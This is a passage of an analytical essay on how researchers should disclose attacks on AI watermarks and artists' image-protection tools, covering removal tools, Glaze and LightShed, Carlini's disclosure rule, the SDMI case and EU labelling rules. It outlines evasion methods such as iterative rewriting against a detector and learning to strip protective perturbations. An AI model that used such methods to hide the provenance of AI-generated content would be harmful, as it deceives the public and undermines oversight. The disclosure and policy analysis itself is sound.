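Removing the text watermark requires rewriting, and SC Media reports that Meyer admitted this part didn't yet work. A later version rewrites more heavily. According to Digital Trends' *This GitHub project wants to strip AI watermarks from your content*, the tool's documentation warns that this can change the text's tone and precision, and offers only a best effort.

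News Anyway says the tool checks the text for a watermark and keeps rewriting it until it no longer detects one. But a check made without Anthropic's detector or key may not predict that detector's result. Similarly, some texts in the tests by Liang and colleagues fooled only the substitute detector.

None of the developers could prove that their tool removed Claude's text watermark, though some of the tools may have. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove the mark completely but that replacing every word will. Diaa and colleagues evaded research watermarks with cheap rewriting models. An organisation with access to the detector could find out which tools work by running a few hundred marked texts through each one and comparing the detector's scores before and after.

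There is little sign that these tools depended on published attacks. Meyer looked into how watermarking works before building the tool, but attributed the speed to earlier experience combining open-source AI models. The press coverage doesn't credit any attack paper. Ordinary programs can strip metadata, and rewording is an obvious thing to try, though researchers had studied it for years, so their work may have influenced developers indirectly.

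A similar market appeared in October 2025 without any need for research. OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 put a visible logo on its videos, and about half a dozen websites soon offered to remove it. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* reports that all three sites it tested removed the logo seamlessly.

These cases support the claim that people will try to remove marks whether or not researchers publish attacks, but they don't show that publication is harmless. The text tools were crude and unverified, and good published code could have improved them. Developers of removal tools can already use public attacks on image watermarks, which are far harder to invent than a program that deletes metadata.

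The tools may also harm the people who download them. SC Media warns of a supply-chain risk in which someone hides malicious code in a program that many people want but few can check. Edwards expects most ordinary people to avoid such programs, so watermarks would probably remain useful in everyday settings. They could become less useful if developers built a reliable remover into software that people already trust.

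### How much should researchers publish?

Researchers can publish all, part, or none of an attack. Each additional part they release changes who can use the attack and what defenders can do about it.

| What researchers release | What attackers gain | What defenders gain |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw exists, and how often the tool fails | A reason to look for the attack | Enough to decide how far to rely on the tool |
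| An outline of how the attack works | Experts can try to rebuild it | Designers can check whether their own tools share the weakness |
| Samples of attacked content | Examples to imitate | Material for training detectors of removal traces |
| Working code | People with modest skills can attack new content | Outsiders can repeat the tests and make new samples |
| A finished app or website | Anyone can use the attack | Little beyond what the code provides |

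These levels are hard to separate when the attack is simple. Reuters could not usefully report that Meta's detector failed on cropped pictures without telling readers that cropping defeats it. The warning was worth giving because people often crop pictures, and the detector's users needed to know about the failure.

Publishing only an outline of a complicated attack is often a good compromise, but it makes the researchers' claims harder to check. Cao and colleagues could run UnMarker because its code was public, and their results cast doubt on the success rate the University of Waterloo had reported. If the code had been secret, people might have kept believing that figure.

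Releasing samples of an attack's output without its code is a useful compromise. Goonatilake and Ateniese trained a detector for one attack using only released pictures. Samples don't let an attacker apply the attack to new pictures, but they also don't let a defender test it on new pictures or with different settings.

Researchers can also share code only with people they have vetted. Grover's developers did something similar in 2019, when they let other researchers request the largest version by email and then released it to everyone several months later. Vetting keeps out casual attackers, but it can also exclude independent testers without a university post, and any recipient could leak the code.

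Withholding code probably delays attackers less than it did in 2020, because AI coding tools can help people turn a published description into a working program. Shevlane and Dafoe had already warned that a paper without code often leads to further work that makes the attack easier to use. They suggest researchers put extra effort into defensive tools and release those more freely than the attack. Cao and colleagues partly did this by publishing MarkNull together with a detector for its traces.

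## When should an attack be disclosed if the tool cannot be patched?

Security researchers usually tell a tool's maker about a flaw privately and give it time to act before they publish. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, is useful only if the maker can act in that time. A flaw is unpatchable if no update can repair it for content already released. Nicholas Carlini argues that researchers should publish attacks on such flaws at once. His argument came from a dispute over tools that protect artists' pictures, and it only partly applies to watermarks.

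### Carlini's rule

In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) places flaws on a spectrum from easy to impossible to repair. A bug in a website is at the easy end because the developers can correct it on their own server, and then nobody can exploit it. A way to read messages encrypted with AES would be at the impossible end. Everyone could switch to a new cipher, but anyone who had saved old encrypted files could now read them.

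Carlini concludes that the easier a flaw is to repair, the longer researchers should wait before publishing. Waiting lets the maker protect its users first. If no repair is possible, waiting only lets more people come to rely on a broken system.

Carlini's disclosures mostly follow this rule. OpenAI got 90 days' notice of an attack that extracted training data from ChatGPT, because it could change the service. Carlini publishes attacks on schemes for encrypting private data sets as soon as possible, because nobody can recall a data set once it has been released. Some flaws that can be fixed also need to be made public eventually. One attack made it possible to tamper with collections of training images for less than $100. The collections' owners added checks before Carlini published the attack, but other people who could have made the same mistake needed to know about it.

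One of Carlini's cases is an exception to the rule. As a first-year student at Berkeley, Carlini found a flaw in the enrolment system that would have let an attacker withdraw other students from the university. The bugs were ordinary and repairable, but everyone who had built the system had left, and nobody else could fix it. Carlini kept quiet for four years. Students couldn't stop using the system, and no other university was likely to adopt it, so a public warning would have protected nobody. The case for early publication therefore also depends on whether people can act on the warning.

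### The quarrel over Glaze

Carlini wrote the essay after Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, criticised him on a public chat server with 15,000 members. Zhao's group had published several defences that Carlini later broke. The latest was Glaze, which is meant to stop people using AI to copy an artist's style.

Glaze and a related tool, Nightshade, make small changes to a picture that hinder AI training. A forger can train an image model on a few of an artist's pictures and generate new ones in the same style. If the artist has treated a realistic charcoal portrait with Glaze, people see almost no difference, but a model may learn it as modern abstract art. Nightshade goes further and leads the model to associate pictures with unrelated concepts. Although neither is a provenance tool, their hidden changes, like a watermark, have to keep working after the picture has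 left its owner's control.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando, Carlini and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They assumed a forger who has only protected pictures by the artist, but who controls the training and can use ordinary image software. The protection sits in fine detail, which an image model tends to replace when it processes a picture, and their attacks exploit this.

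The study covered ten artists, five historical and five living. For each, the researchers trained a model on 18 protected pictures, generated new pictures for ten prompts, and paired them with pictures from a model trained on unprotected work. Five paid online raters judged each pair for quality and for style. Raters would have preferred the forger's picture about half the time if an attack had made the protection useless, and almost never if the protection had worked perfectly.

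With the best single attack, raters preferred the forger's picture more than 40% of the time for the median artist, whichever tool had protected the art. The attack worked about equally well on historical artists (42.2%) and living ones (43.5%). Even when the researchers made no attempt to get around Glaze, raters preferred the forger's picture 30% of the time, whereas Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues think small differences in the training software explain the gap.

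They also report that a forger who tried four methods and kept the best picture each time did better than one who worked from unprotected art. That comparison favors the attack, because the first forger had four tries and the second had one. If all five pictures were equally good on average, one of the first forger's four would be the best four times in five. But real forgers can keep their best attempt too, so the result is still relevant to artists.

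Most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached didn't want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses, so most of the raters weren't artists. The researchers argue that many people who buy digital art aren't experts either.

Hönig and colleagues gave the toolmakers their results before publishing but didn't wait for a fix. The Glaze Project thanked them for the notice and released version 2.1, which added protection against the attack. The project's tests confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. They also found that it often damaged pictures, especially faces and textured or high-contrast art, although the project later got better results with the researchers' code than with its first imitation of the attack. Hönig and colleagues reply that the update does nothing for pictures already online and that a future attack may defeat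 it too.

The two sides also disagree about whether a flawed tool is better than none. The Glaze Project points to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though some attacks get past them. It expects artists to update the tool and treat their pictures again. But while an updated spam filter can block the next copy of a message it missed, updating the tool can't change a picture that a forger has already downloaded.

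Hönig and colleagues claim that a weak tool can harm artists who would have been more cautious without it. An artist who would have kept the work offline may lose a lot by trusting Glaze, while one who has to post a portfolio to get commissions loses little beyond a slight change in how the pictures look. The Glaze Project understood the paper to make a broader claim, that imperfect protection is always worse than none.

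The Glaze Project warns on its website that a future method could leave previously protected art vulnerable. It also keeps Glaze's code private to make adaptive attacks harder. Kerckhoffs advised against relying on this kind of secrecy.

### LightShed

A year later, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) published *LightShed*, an attack that only needed to run the protection tools and didn't require Glaze's private code. Anyone can run these tools on their own pictures to produce as many protected examples as they like. The LightShed program learns from such examples what the protection looks like, then recognises it in other pictures and removes it.

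LightShed recognised 99.98% of the pictures treated with Nightshade and raised no false alarms on untreated ones. Publicity, including TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025), features the 99.98%, but that figure measures how well the program recognises protected pictures, not how well a model can learn from the cleaned ones. Recognition alone could even help artists who want their work kept out of training data, if a company used it to exclude protected pictures.

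The University of Cambridge says people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times, and the LightShed researchers hoped publicity would alert artists to the problem. The universities announced the result in June 2025, about two months before the researchers presented the paper at a conference. In an article excerpted in Briefly's *Tech to protect images against AI scrapers can be beaten*, the researchers said they had followed strict responsible disclosure protocols. LightShed's project page offers the code only on request and only for research.

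Restricting the code may not have held attackers back for long. In February 2026, *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* reported that general-purpose image models could remove several kinds of protection without special training. In a user study on Mist, this approach did better than LightShed. So within eight months of LightShed's announcement, attackers no longer needed LightShed's code to defeat Mist. The researchers notified the makers of the affected tools and published their own code. They also tried two schemes for making protection resist their attack, and both failed.

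### What a 90-day delay costs

Suppose artists have released 100,000 protected pictures a day for a year, so 36.5 million are online. If researchers publish an attack today, all of those pictures lose their protection. If they wait 90 days, artists release another 9 million, and 45.5 million pictures lose their protection. A forger can save the pictures now and use the attack whenever it appears.

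Carlini calls it "strictly better" to publish such an attack as early as possible. But the figure of 9 million depends on some assumptions.

It assumes that no repair can protect the pictures released during those 90 days. If the maker could produce a working update in ten days and artists installed it at once, private notice might leave only 1 million more pictures exposed. The update would still not protect the first 36.5 million.

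It also assumes that artists would stop releasing pictures if warned. If only one in five stopped, immediate publication would spare 1.8 million pictures, and the other 7.2 million would still go online. There is little evidence about how artists respond. Best of AI's *Tool preventing AI mimicry cracked; artists wonder what's next* (2024), a summary of an Ars Technica article, reports a surge in requests for Glaze around the time the attack became public. It attributes the demand to artists' fear of imitation, so it doesn't show that they considered the attack and chose Glaze anyway. But the surge does show that news of an attack doesn't always drive users away.

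A common argument is that somebody else would find the attack anyway. This matters little when choosing between publishing today and publishing in 90 days, because the attack becomes public either way. It matters much more when the alternative is keeping the attack secret for good, because secrecy would protect all the pictures if nobody else ever found the attack.

Keeping the attack on Glaze secret forever was unlikely to work. Hönig and colleagues used techniques older than the protection tools, so forgers may have been getting round the tools from the start. Others can also find an attack quickly. A week after Carlini's team published a way to steal part of a language model, another group published the same attack, which it had discovered independently.

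Even so, "strictly better" is too strong, because a 90-day delay protects the 36.5 million older pictures for that long from forgers who don't yet know the attack. The benefit is small for a picture that will sell for decades.

### Does the rule carry over to watermarks?

A company that watermarks its pictures can strengthen the mark in future pictures but not in existing ones. An artist who uses Glaze has the same problem. But the figure of 9 million doesn't apply to watermarks. An artist may release a picture because Glaze seems to make it safe, while people make AI pictures whether or not the watermark works. A warning therefore won't reduce the number of marked pictures, though it can change how people interpret a missing mark.

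A newsroom can act on a warning, but someone who sees a fake on social media is more like the Berkeley students than like an artist using Glaze, because that person never chose to rely on a watermark and can't opt out of being deceived.

Suppose a few attackers already know how to remove a watermark and release 100 unmarked fakes a day. Nobody suspects a problem, so all 100 deceive people. If researchers warn that the watermark can be removed, newsrooms and platforms check more carefully. Half of the fakes pass through these organisations, which now catch 80% of that half, so 60 fakes a day still deceive people. If researchers also publish the method and the number of fakes rises to 1,000 a day, 600 deceive people.

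In this example, the best choice is to publish the warning without the method. Publishing both is better than silence only if fakes stay below about 167 a day. That is plausible for an obvious method such as rewording a text, but less so for a complicated attack that comes with a free program.

Old content also matters less for removing a watermark than for copying an artist's style. A forger wants an artist's existing pictures because they show the style. Someone who wants to spread a fake can usually make a new picture, which will carry the company's latest watermark. Improving the watermark can therefore make new fakes harder to disguise. This doesn't help if the attacker can still use an older model, or if the attack can remove nearly any watermark by redrawing the picture.

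How long researchers should wait to publish depends on which part of the system has the flaw. A flaw in a detector that runs on a company's servers resembles Carlini's website example, so the company should have time to act before researchers publish.

Forgery is harder to deal with. Suppose researchers find a way to copy a company's mark onto other pictures. The company can switch to a new key, but if its detector still accepts the old one, forgers can keep using it. If the detector rejects the old key, it will no longer recognise the genuine marks in older pictures. Nikon had a similar problem when it revoked its cameras' certificates, which affected honest photographers as well as forgers.

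In this case, a 90-day delay could add 9 million pictures to the problem if the company marks 100,000 a day and doesn't know that its key is unsafe. The researchers need to warn the company privately at once so that it can change the key. They can do this without telling the public how to forge the mark. The public needs to know fairly soon that a mark made with the old key is no longer good evidence, because someone may be using a forged mark to discredit a genuine photograph.

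### What researchers do in practice

Researchers who publish attacks on watermarks and image protection tools now often explain how they tried to limit the harm, but their precautions vary. Hönig and colleagues notified the tools' makers in advance and showed living artists' work only with permission. The LightShed team restricted access to its code. Cao and colleagues published the MarkNull attack together with a detector for the traces it leaves.

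Cao and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that people could misuse MarkNull to spread misinformation or avoid copyright claims. They say they limited the rate of their tests on SynthID and left out instructions aimed at attacking systems in use. But they also published all their source code, a trained model for the fast version of the attack, and a step-by-step guide to the files, so leaving instructions out of the paper offers little protection.

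In the statement, the researchers also say they "will disclose" the problems with SynthID to Google's security team. They give no date for this and no response from Google, so readers can't tell whether Google had a chance to act before the code became public. Such statements would be more useful if they included the date of the notice, the maker's reply and the reason for the length of the wait before publication.

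Cao and colleagues defend publication mainly as making watermark testing more transparent. They could also have used Carlini's argument, since no update can strengthen the marks in pictures already downloaded. But that argument would justify an early warning more easily than the release of a ready-made program. Google may have been able to improve its detector, and only Google could have judged how long that would take.

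### The cryptography disclosures of late 2026

Carlini gave a break of AES as the clearest example of an attack that should be published immediately. Two AI companies recently faced a similar decision about flaws in widely used cryptography, and they separated the warning from the method.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results. One paper describes a new attack that would need a quantum computer, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack doesn't break the current US standards for this kind of encryption. Publishing it therefore gave nobody an immediate way to read other people's messages, and let other cryptographers check the work and look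 for improvements.

Five days later, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found other weaknesses, this time in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers. They urged everyone to adopt those standards and moved their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

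By Carlini's rule, this looks like a case for immediate publication, because the weaknesses are in the mathematics and no update can protect encrypted messages that someone has already copied. But Carlini favors speed mainly because people will keep trusting a broken system until they hear about it, and the announcement gave them a reason to switch systems without revealing the method to attackers.

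This approach works only if people believe the warning. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*, a Czech report that cites Axios, describes the difficulty of warning the public without causing panic or helping people who want to misuse AI. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, so the public didn't have to rely entirely on two companies with an interest in showing how capable their models are. But because the companies named no algorithms, an organisation can't tell from the announcement which of its systems to replace first.

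The case for withholding the methods also depends on how soon someone else will find them. OpenAI and Anthropic need up to about seven months to finish moving their own systems. If the chance of rediscovery were 5.7% a year, the rate RAND found for ordinary software flaws, the chance over those seven months would be only about 3%. If it were 50% a year, the chance would be about 33%. Two companies found weaknesses separately and AI is improving quickly, so the software figure is probably too low. Even at 33%, secrecy would still be somewhat useful while people replace the affected systems, but a long delay would be dangerous.

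Governments may want to slow the research itself. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the US National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. The companies' joint statement suggested that they were continuing it.

In an essay published that week, Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who has won the Turing Award, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. If responsible researchers stop looking, Goldwasser argued, others may find the same weaknesses and use them in secret. Researchers can keep looking for flaws and still withhold a method for a time.

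The same approach would be harder to use for watermarks. People who rely on weak encryption can move to a standard that cryptographers have already tested, but a newsroom that learns of a flaw in a watermark may have nothing better to switch to. There is also no obvious public body that could confirm that an unpublished attack on SynthID works. Without one, researchers who withhold their method are asking people to take their word for it, and the company can deny the claim.

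## What do laws and codes require, and are independent testers protected?

Researchers who attack a company's tool can be sued or lose their accounts, sometimes even after the company invited the attack. EU law now requires AI companies to mark what their systems produce, and several of the largest have signed a code that commits them to testing those marks. But the code lets companies decide whether outsiders take part, and gives little protection to people who test uninvited.

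### The SDMI challenge

The best-known legal threat over an attack on watermarks followed a public challenge in September 2000. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music-industry companies, invited the public to break six anti-piracy technologies. Four of them were audio watermarks, meant to help control which songs a music player would accept.

Craver, McGregor and colleagues describe the rules of SDMI's contest in *Reading Between the Lines*. For each watermark, contestants received one song both with and without the mark, and a second song only with it. They had about three weeks to make the second song's mark undetectable without spoiling the sound. SDMI didn't explain how the watermarks worked, but contestants could use an automatic checker to find out whether an attempt had succeeded. A real pirate would have had more information than the contestants and no deadline.

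A team led by Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, used the pairs of songs to study what the watermarks changed. The checker confirmed that the team's attacks worked on all four watermarks. But BetaNews' *Security Firm Claims Win Over Hackers In SDMI Challenge* (2000) reports that Verance, which made one of the watermarks, declared victory while SDMI was still analysing the 447 attempts it had received. According to The Register (2000), a second stage of the contest had no automatic checker, so only SDMI could say who had succeeded.

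Successful contestants could share a small cash prize if they signed away the right to discuss their findings. Felten's team gave up the money in order to publish.

In April 2001, about two weeks before the team was due to present its paper at a workshop, Matthew Oppenheim, a lawyer at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) and SDMI's secretary, wrote to Felten. Oppenheim (2001), in *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*, accepted that the researchers seemed to want to keep SDMI from adopting a flawed system. But Verance's watermark was already in commercial use, and he warned that publishing the attacks could expose the team to action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). He asked Felten to withdraw the paper and make sure the workshop's copies were destroyed. He also sent the letter to the workshop's chair, the head of the US Navy laboratory where the chair worked, and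 two officials at Princeton.

To download the contest's songs, contestants had to accept an agreement that let them attack those files while it ran. Oppenheim argued that the agreement didn't expressly allow them to publish what they learned, so SDMI's promise not to use the DMCA against them didn't cover the paper.

Three days earlier, a Verance executive had asked Felten only to leave out exact numbers that would mainly help people copy the attacks. That request was reasonable, but Oppenheim's letter escalated it to a threat against publishing at all.

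The team withdrew the paper, then sued in June for a ruling that it had the right to publish. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, helped with the suit. The RIAA and SDMI replied that they had never intended to sue and promised not to take action over the papers named in the case. The paper came out at a security conference in August, about four months late.

Judge Garrett Brown of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey dismissed the case that November. The *Final Hearing Transcript, Felten v. RIAA* (2001) shows that he saw no real dispute to settle, because the industry had promised not to sue and the government didn't think the law covered the team's work. He compared the researchers to Don Quixotes who mistook windmills for giants. He didn't decide whether the law's exceptions for research would protect someone who was prosecuted, saying only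 that a court could not speculate.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002) reports that Felten's team decided not to appeal. Felten would have preferred an enforceable ruling but accepted assurances from the industry and the government.

The industry's promise gave other researchers less protection. It covered three papers that already existed, and the RIAA's lawyer told the court that nobody could give assurances about the future. The Electronic Frontier Foundation lists a statement filed in the case from Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer who had found severe flaws in HDCP, an Intel system for protecting video signals. Ferguson sometimes travelled to the United States and kept the details of the flaws secret for fear of a lawsuit or arrest. Intel wasn't a party to Felten's case, so the promise didn't protect him.

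### The law behind the threat

The threat relied on section 1201 of US copyright law, which the DMCA added in 1998. Its text, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, bans getting around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work and supplying tools made mainly for that purpose. For measures that restrict copying rather than access, the law bans only supplying the tools, as the Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* explains, but someone who uses one to make a copy may still infringe copyright.

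The law's exception for encryption research covers only methods of scrambling and unscrambling information. Researchers must first make a good-faith effort to get permission. A court would also consider their training, whether they told the copyright owner what they had found, and whether they published it in a way that advanced knowledge or helped infringers. They may share their tools with collaborators and people who check their work, but not with the public.

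A second exception, for security testing, applies to people who test a computer with its owner's permission. Neither exception clearly covered the work of Felten's team, because an audio watermark doesn't scramble a song and a song isn't a computer.

Today's researchers probably face less risk from section 1201, because AI watermarks serve a different purpose. SDMI's watermark was meant to affect whether a player would accept a song. Anyone can open and copy a picture that carries SynthID, so it is hard to argue that the watermark controls access or prevents copying. The argument is stronger for Glaze, because artists use it to restrict how others can use copyrighted work.

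The neighbouring section 1202 bans people from removing copyright information, such as a photographer's name, if they know or should know that this will help someone infringe copyright. A C2PA record can contain that name. Testers who strip the record from their own pictures to see whether a checker detects the removal aren't helping anyone infringe.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from the ban on bypassing access controls. The Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024) explains that applicants must show that the ban is likely to hinder lawful uses of copyrighted works. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption to study the trustworthiness of AI systems.

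Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Copyright Office, recommended against the proposed exemption for AI security research. A Commerce Department agency had supported an AI exemption modelled on an existing one for security research, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. Perlmutter reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, so an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns" (decision quoted by Levy for Bloomberg Law). An official told IPWatchdog that the office was not judging the research itself, which fell outside section 1201 (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). The Librarian of Congress accepted the recommendation.

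Perlmutter's reasoning applies to most tests of provenance tools. A company that closes a tester's account for sending too many queries is enforcing its terms of service, and a copyright exemption wouldn't restore the account. An exemption also wouldn't have let researchers release attack tools that section 1201 forbids, because the Librarian can lift only the ban on getting around access controls, not the bans on supplying tools.

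### What the EU requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, given its cost and the state of the art. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's Q&A page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

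The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues), which the European Commission published on 10 June 2026, sets out the practical details of what providers must do if they sign. The Commission says that signatories can use these measures to show that they comply with the Act. Other companies have to convince national authorities that their own measures are adequate. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026).

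Signatories must use both signed metadata and a watermark for most pictures, sound and video. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if the passage is longer than 200 tokens. In the test described earlier, OpenAI's textGrain detector caught about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages.

Slaughter and May (2026), a law firm, notes that the Commission consulted on two earlier drafts within six months. The first, from December 2025, also called for companies to keep fingerprints (compact descriptions of files that let a company recognise them later) or logs of their output where necessary. The second, from March 2026, made this optional, as did the final text. A log can identify a company's output after someone has removed the watermark, so the change took away a possible backup. It also reduced how much information about people's AI use companies would have to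 store.

### What signatories must test

Measure 4.2 requires signatories to test their marks before releasing a system and regularly afterwards, under conditions that represent real use. Measure 3.3 treats ordinary changes and attacks separately.

Marks and detectors must withstand ordinary changes as far as technically feasible. These changes include compression, screenshots and cropping and, for text, paraphrasing and translation into another language and back. This is a demanding standard for text watermarks, and researchers usually count paraphrasing as an attack rather than an ordinary change. A company whose text watermark doesn't survive paraphrasing will have to argue that nothing better was feasible.

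The rule for attacks is looser. Signatories must assess how well their marks resist copying, removal, modification and regeneration, which means using another model to redraw a picture or rewrite a text. The Code doesn't set a maximum success rate for any of these attacks, so a company that finds an attack removes 90% of its marks has made the required assessment. An authority could still ask whether a stronger mark was feasible.

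Under Measure 3.3, companies must also judge resistance to attack by whether their tools can detect tampering with a mark that is meant to misrepresent where content came from. This makes sense for forgery, but a successful removal may leave no mark to examine. Companies must also report the same kinds of error rates for attacked content as for unaltered content, which should show how many marks an attack removed.

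The Code requires companies that sign it to test against "plausible real-world threats" but lets them choose the attacks, and the results will depend heavily on that choice. A company could test only simple word changes and leave out adapted rewriting models, which beat all four main watermarks in the study by Diaa and colleagues. Until the EU's AI Office endorses common benchmarks, companies test against their own benchmarks and industry best practice, so readers can't compare one company's results with a rival's.

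Nothing obliges a company to let outsiders run these tests. Under Measure 4.2, signatories "may" involve independent experts, especially for red teaming, and Measure 3.5 encourages them to organise or join red-team exercises. The Code defines both words to mean that a measure is purely voluntary. The lack of a requirement is a serious gap, because designers have often overestimated their own defences. But compulsory outside testing would be hard for the many small companies that have signed, and a provider that uses someone else's watermark may rely on that supplier's tests. The Code could have required outside tests only from the few companies whose watermarks everyone else uses.

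Signatories to the Code must track well-supported third-party reports of shortcomings and take corrective action. Reuters' test of Meta's detector would be a good example, since cropping is on the Code's list of ordinary changes. But the Code sets no deadline for a fix and doesn't require the company to answer whoever reported the problem or tell the public. If the company does nothing, the tester can complain to a national authority under Article 85 of the Act. The authority can ask for the company's compliance documents and access to its marks and detector, but it must protect trade secrets, so the public may never see the test results.

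A signatory that replaces its detector must make sure the new one still recognises older marks (Measure 2.1.4). This rule is sensible in normal circumstances, but it could make it harder for a company to reject an old key that forgers have learned to copy. The company could report marks made with that key as uncertain, which would warn people without ignoring the genuine marks.

### Who may remove a mark?

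Measure 1.2 requires signatories to keep existing metadata when someone feeds a marked file into their system. Their terms of use or documentation must also forbid users and third parties from intentionally removing or altering that metadata. Both rules allow good-faith processing for legitimate purposes, and the Code names security audits and research as examples. Providers of open-source systems need only alert users to the practice, because such a ban could conflict with an open licence.

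The exception is useful to testers checking, for example, whether a platform notices that a signed record is missing. But it covers metadata and not watermarks, so the Code doesn't require companies either to ban watermark removal or to allow it for research. The exception also shapes only the terms a company writes for its users, which is weaker than a legal right. If a company decides that a tester acted in bad faith, the Code has no procedure for settling the disagreement.

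Measure 1.2 also forbids signatories to put on the market, or promote, tools whose purpose is to circumvent machine-readable marks. The ban covers both watermarks and metadata, with no exception for research. Most academic researchers are unaffected because their universities haven't signed, but the ban could restrict researchers at companies that have. Suppose a red team at Google or Meta builds a program that removes a rival's watermark and wants to release the code so that others can repeat the test. The company could argue that the program's purpose is to measure robustness, or that free research code isn't a product on the market. Its lawyers might still prefer to publish only the results.

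Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has also signed the Code. GitHub hosts the most popular of the removal tools released in August, but it isn't clear whether hosting someone else's program counts as making it available on the market. A strict reading could lead code-sharing sites to take down research code along with removal tools, since the two can look alike.

### Who may use the detectors?

Researchers gain more from the Code's rules on access to detectors. Under Measure 2.1.1, signatories must provide a free way to check for their marks. Small providers may charge heavy users, but regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society groups always get free, unlimited checks.

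The last condition matters because a proper test needs many checks. A researcher who tries 20 kinds of edit on 300 texts each needs 6,000 checks. With a cap of 100 a day, that would take two months.

Measure 2.1.2 makes an exception for text watermarks. Companies may keep the general public from using text watermark detectors for now, because these are less reliable and could mislead people. They must still admit verified experts with a legitimate need, including independent researchers, and must lift the restriction once more reliable detectors have become the state of the art. The Code therefore allows Anthropic and OpenAI to limit their text detectors to selected users, as both now do.

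Restricting access also makes evasion harder, but a company still has to decide who counts as an expert. A camera owner found the flaw in Nikon's signing system, and someone like that might struggle to prove their expertise before making a discovery. The Code lists independent researchers separately from research institutions, which gives people without a university post some grounds to ask for access.

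Access to a detector may not include permission to attack the watermark. The stated purpose of access is to check whether content came from the company's system. To test how well a watermark resists an adaptive attack, a tester has to alter a text, check it and alter it again, as an attacker would. OpenAI's rules for its public checker forbid this. The Code encourages companies to limit the rate of queries as a defence against attacks, but it doesn't explain how this fits with unlimited access for researchers. The simplest reading is that the limits don't apply to researchers, but a company could reasonably worry that an attacker would use a stolen research account. A written agreement that lets named researchers run attacks would settle whether this testing is allowed.

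By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together. One option is a public signpost in each file that shows which company's detector to use, so that a newsroom doesn't have to try a dozen. But an attacker could also read the signpost to learn which watermark a file carries, and Bulychev and colleagues found that attackers who know this can choose a more effective attack. The Code requires that the solution not weaken the watermarks and that it include safeguards against misuse, so companies should test it against attackers who can read the signpost.

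### China and the United States

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require AI services to put a label in a file's metadata and encourage them to add a watermark. Article 10 forbids any person or organisation from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the required labels, or from providing tools or services that help others do so.

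The Measures have no explicit exception for research, so a tester would have to rely on the word "maliciously". That should protect someone who removes labels from test files and reports the result to the maker. It is less certain to protect someone who publishes the removal software, since others could use it maliciously. The EU's AI Act has no general ban of this kind. Article 50(2) imposes duties on the companies that make AI systems, and the Code affects other people mainly through those companies' terms of use.

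In the United States, the closest federal proposal is the COPIED Act, which senators introduced in 2024 and again in 2025. It would ban knowingly removing or tampering with provenance information as part of an unfair or deceptive commercial practice. This wording is better for testers than a general ban, because a researcher who removes a mark from a test picture and says so isn't deceiving anyone.

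Starting in 2027, a 2025 amendment to California's AI Transparency Act will forbid large online platforms from knowingly stripping standard provenance data from uploaded content. The ban doesn't make testing riskier, and it should reduce the accidental loss of signed metadata, which is much more common than deliberate removal.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise or rule that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits and account bans. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that AI companies' terms of service, written to stop misuse, also discourage honest safety research. A researcher testing whether a model will misbehave looks much like someone misusing it, so the company may close the researcher's account. Some companies offered researchers special access, but they chose who got it and could favour people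 likely to be friendly to the company.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that a company make two separate promises to people who follow its rules for reporting flaws. It would agree not to sue them and not to suspend their accounts. To keep the company from picking its own critics, an independent body such as a university could decide who qualifies, or researchers could appeal against a suspension.

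The second promise matters more for testing provenance tools because lawsuits over such research seem to be rare, while a closed account can end a project immediately. It is also harder to keep, since a company has to tell testers from attackers while the queries are coming in. For a watermark detector, researchers could register their accounts and test dates in advance. The company could then still block unregistered accounts that used the same method.

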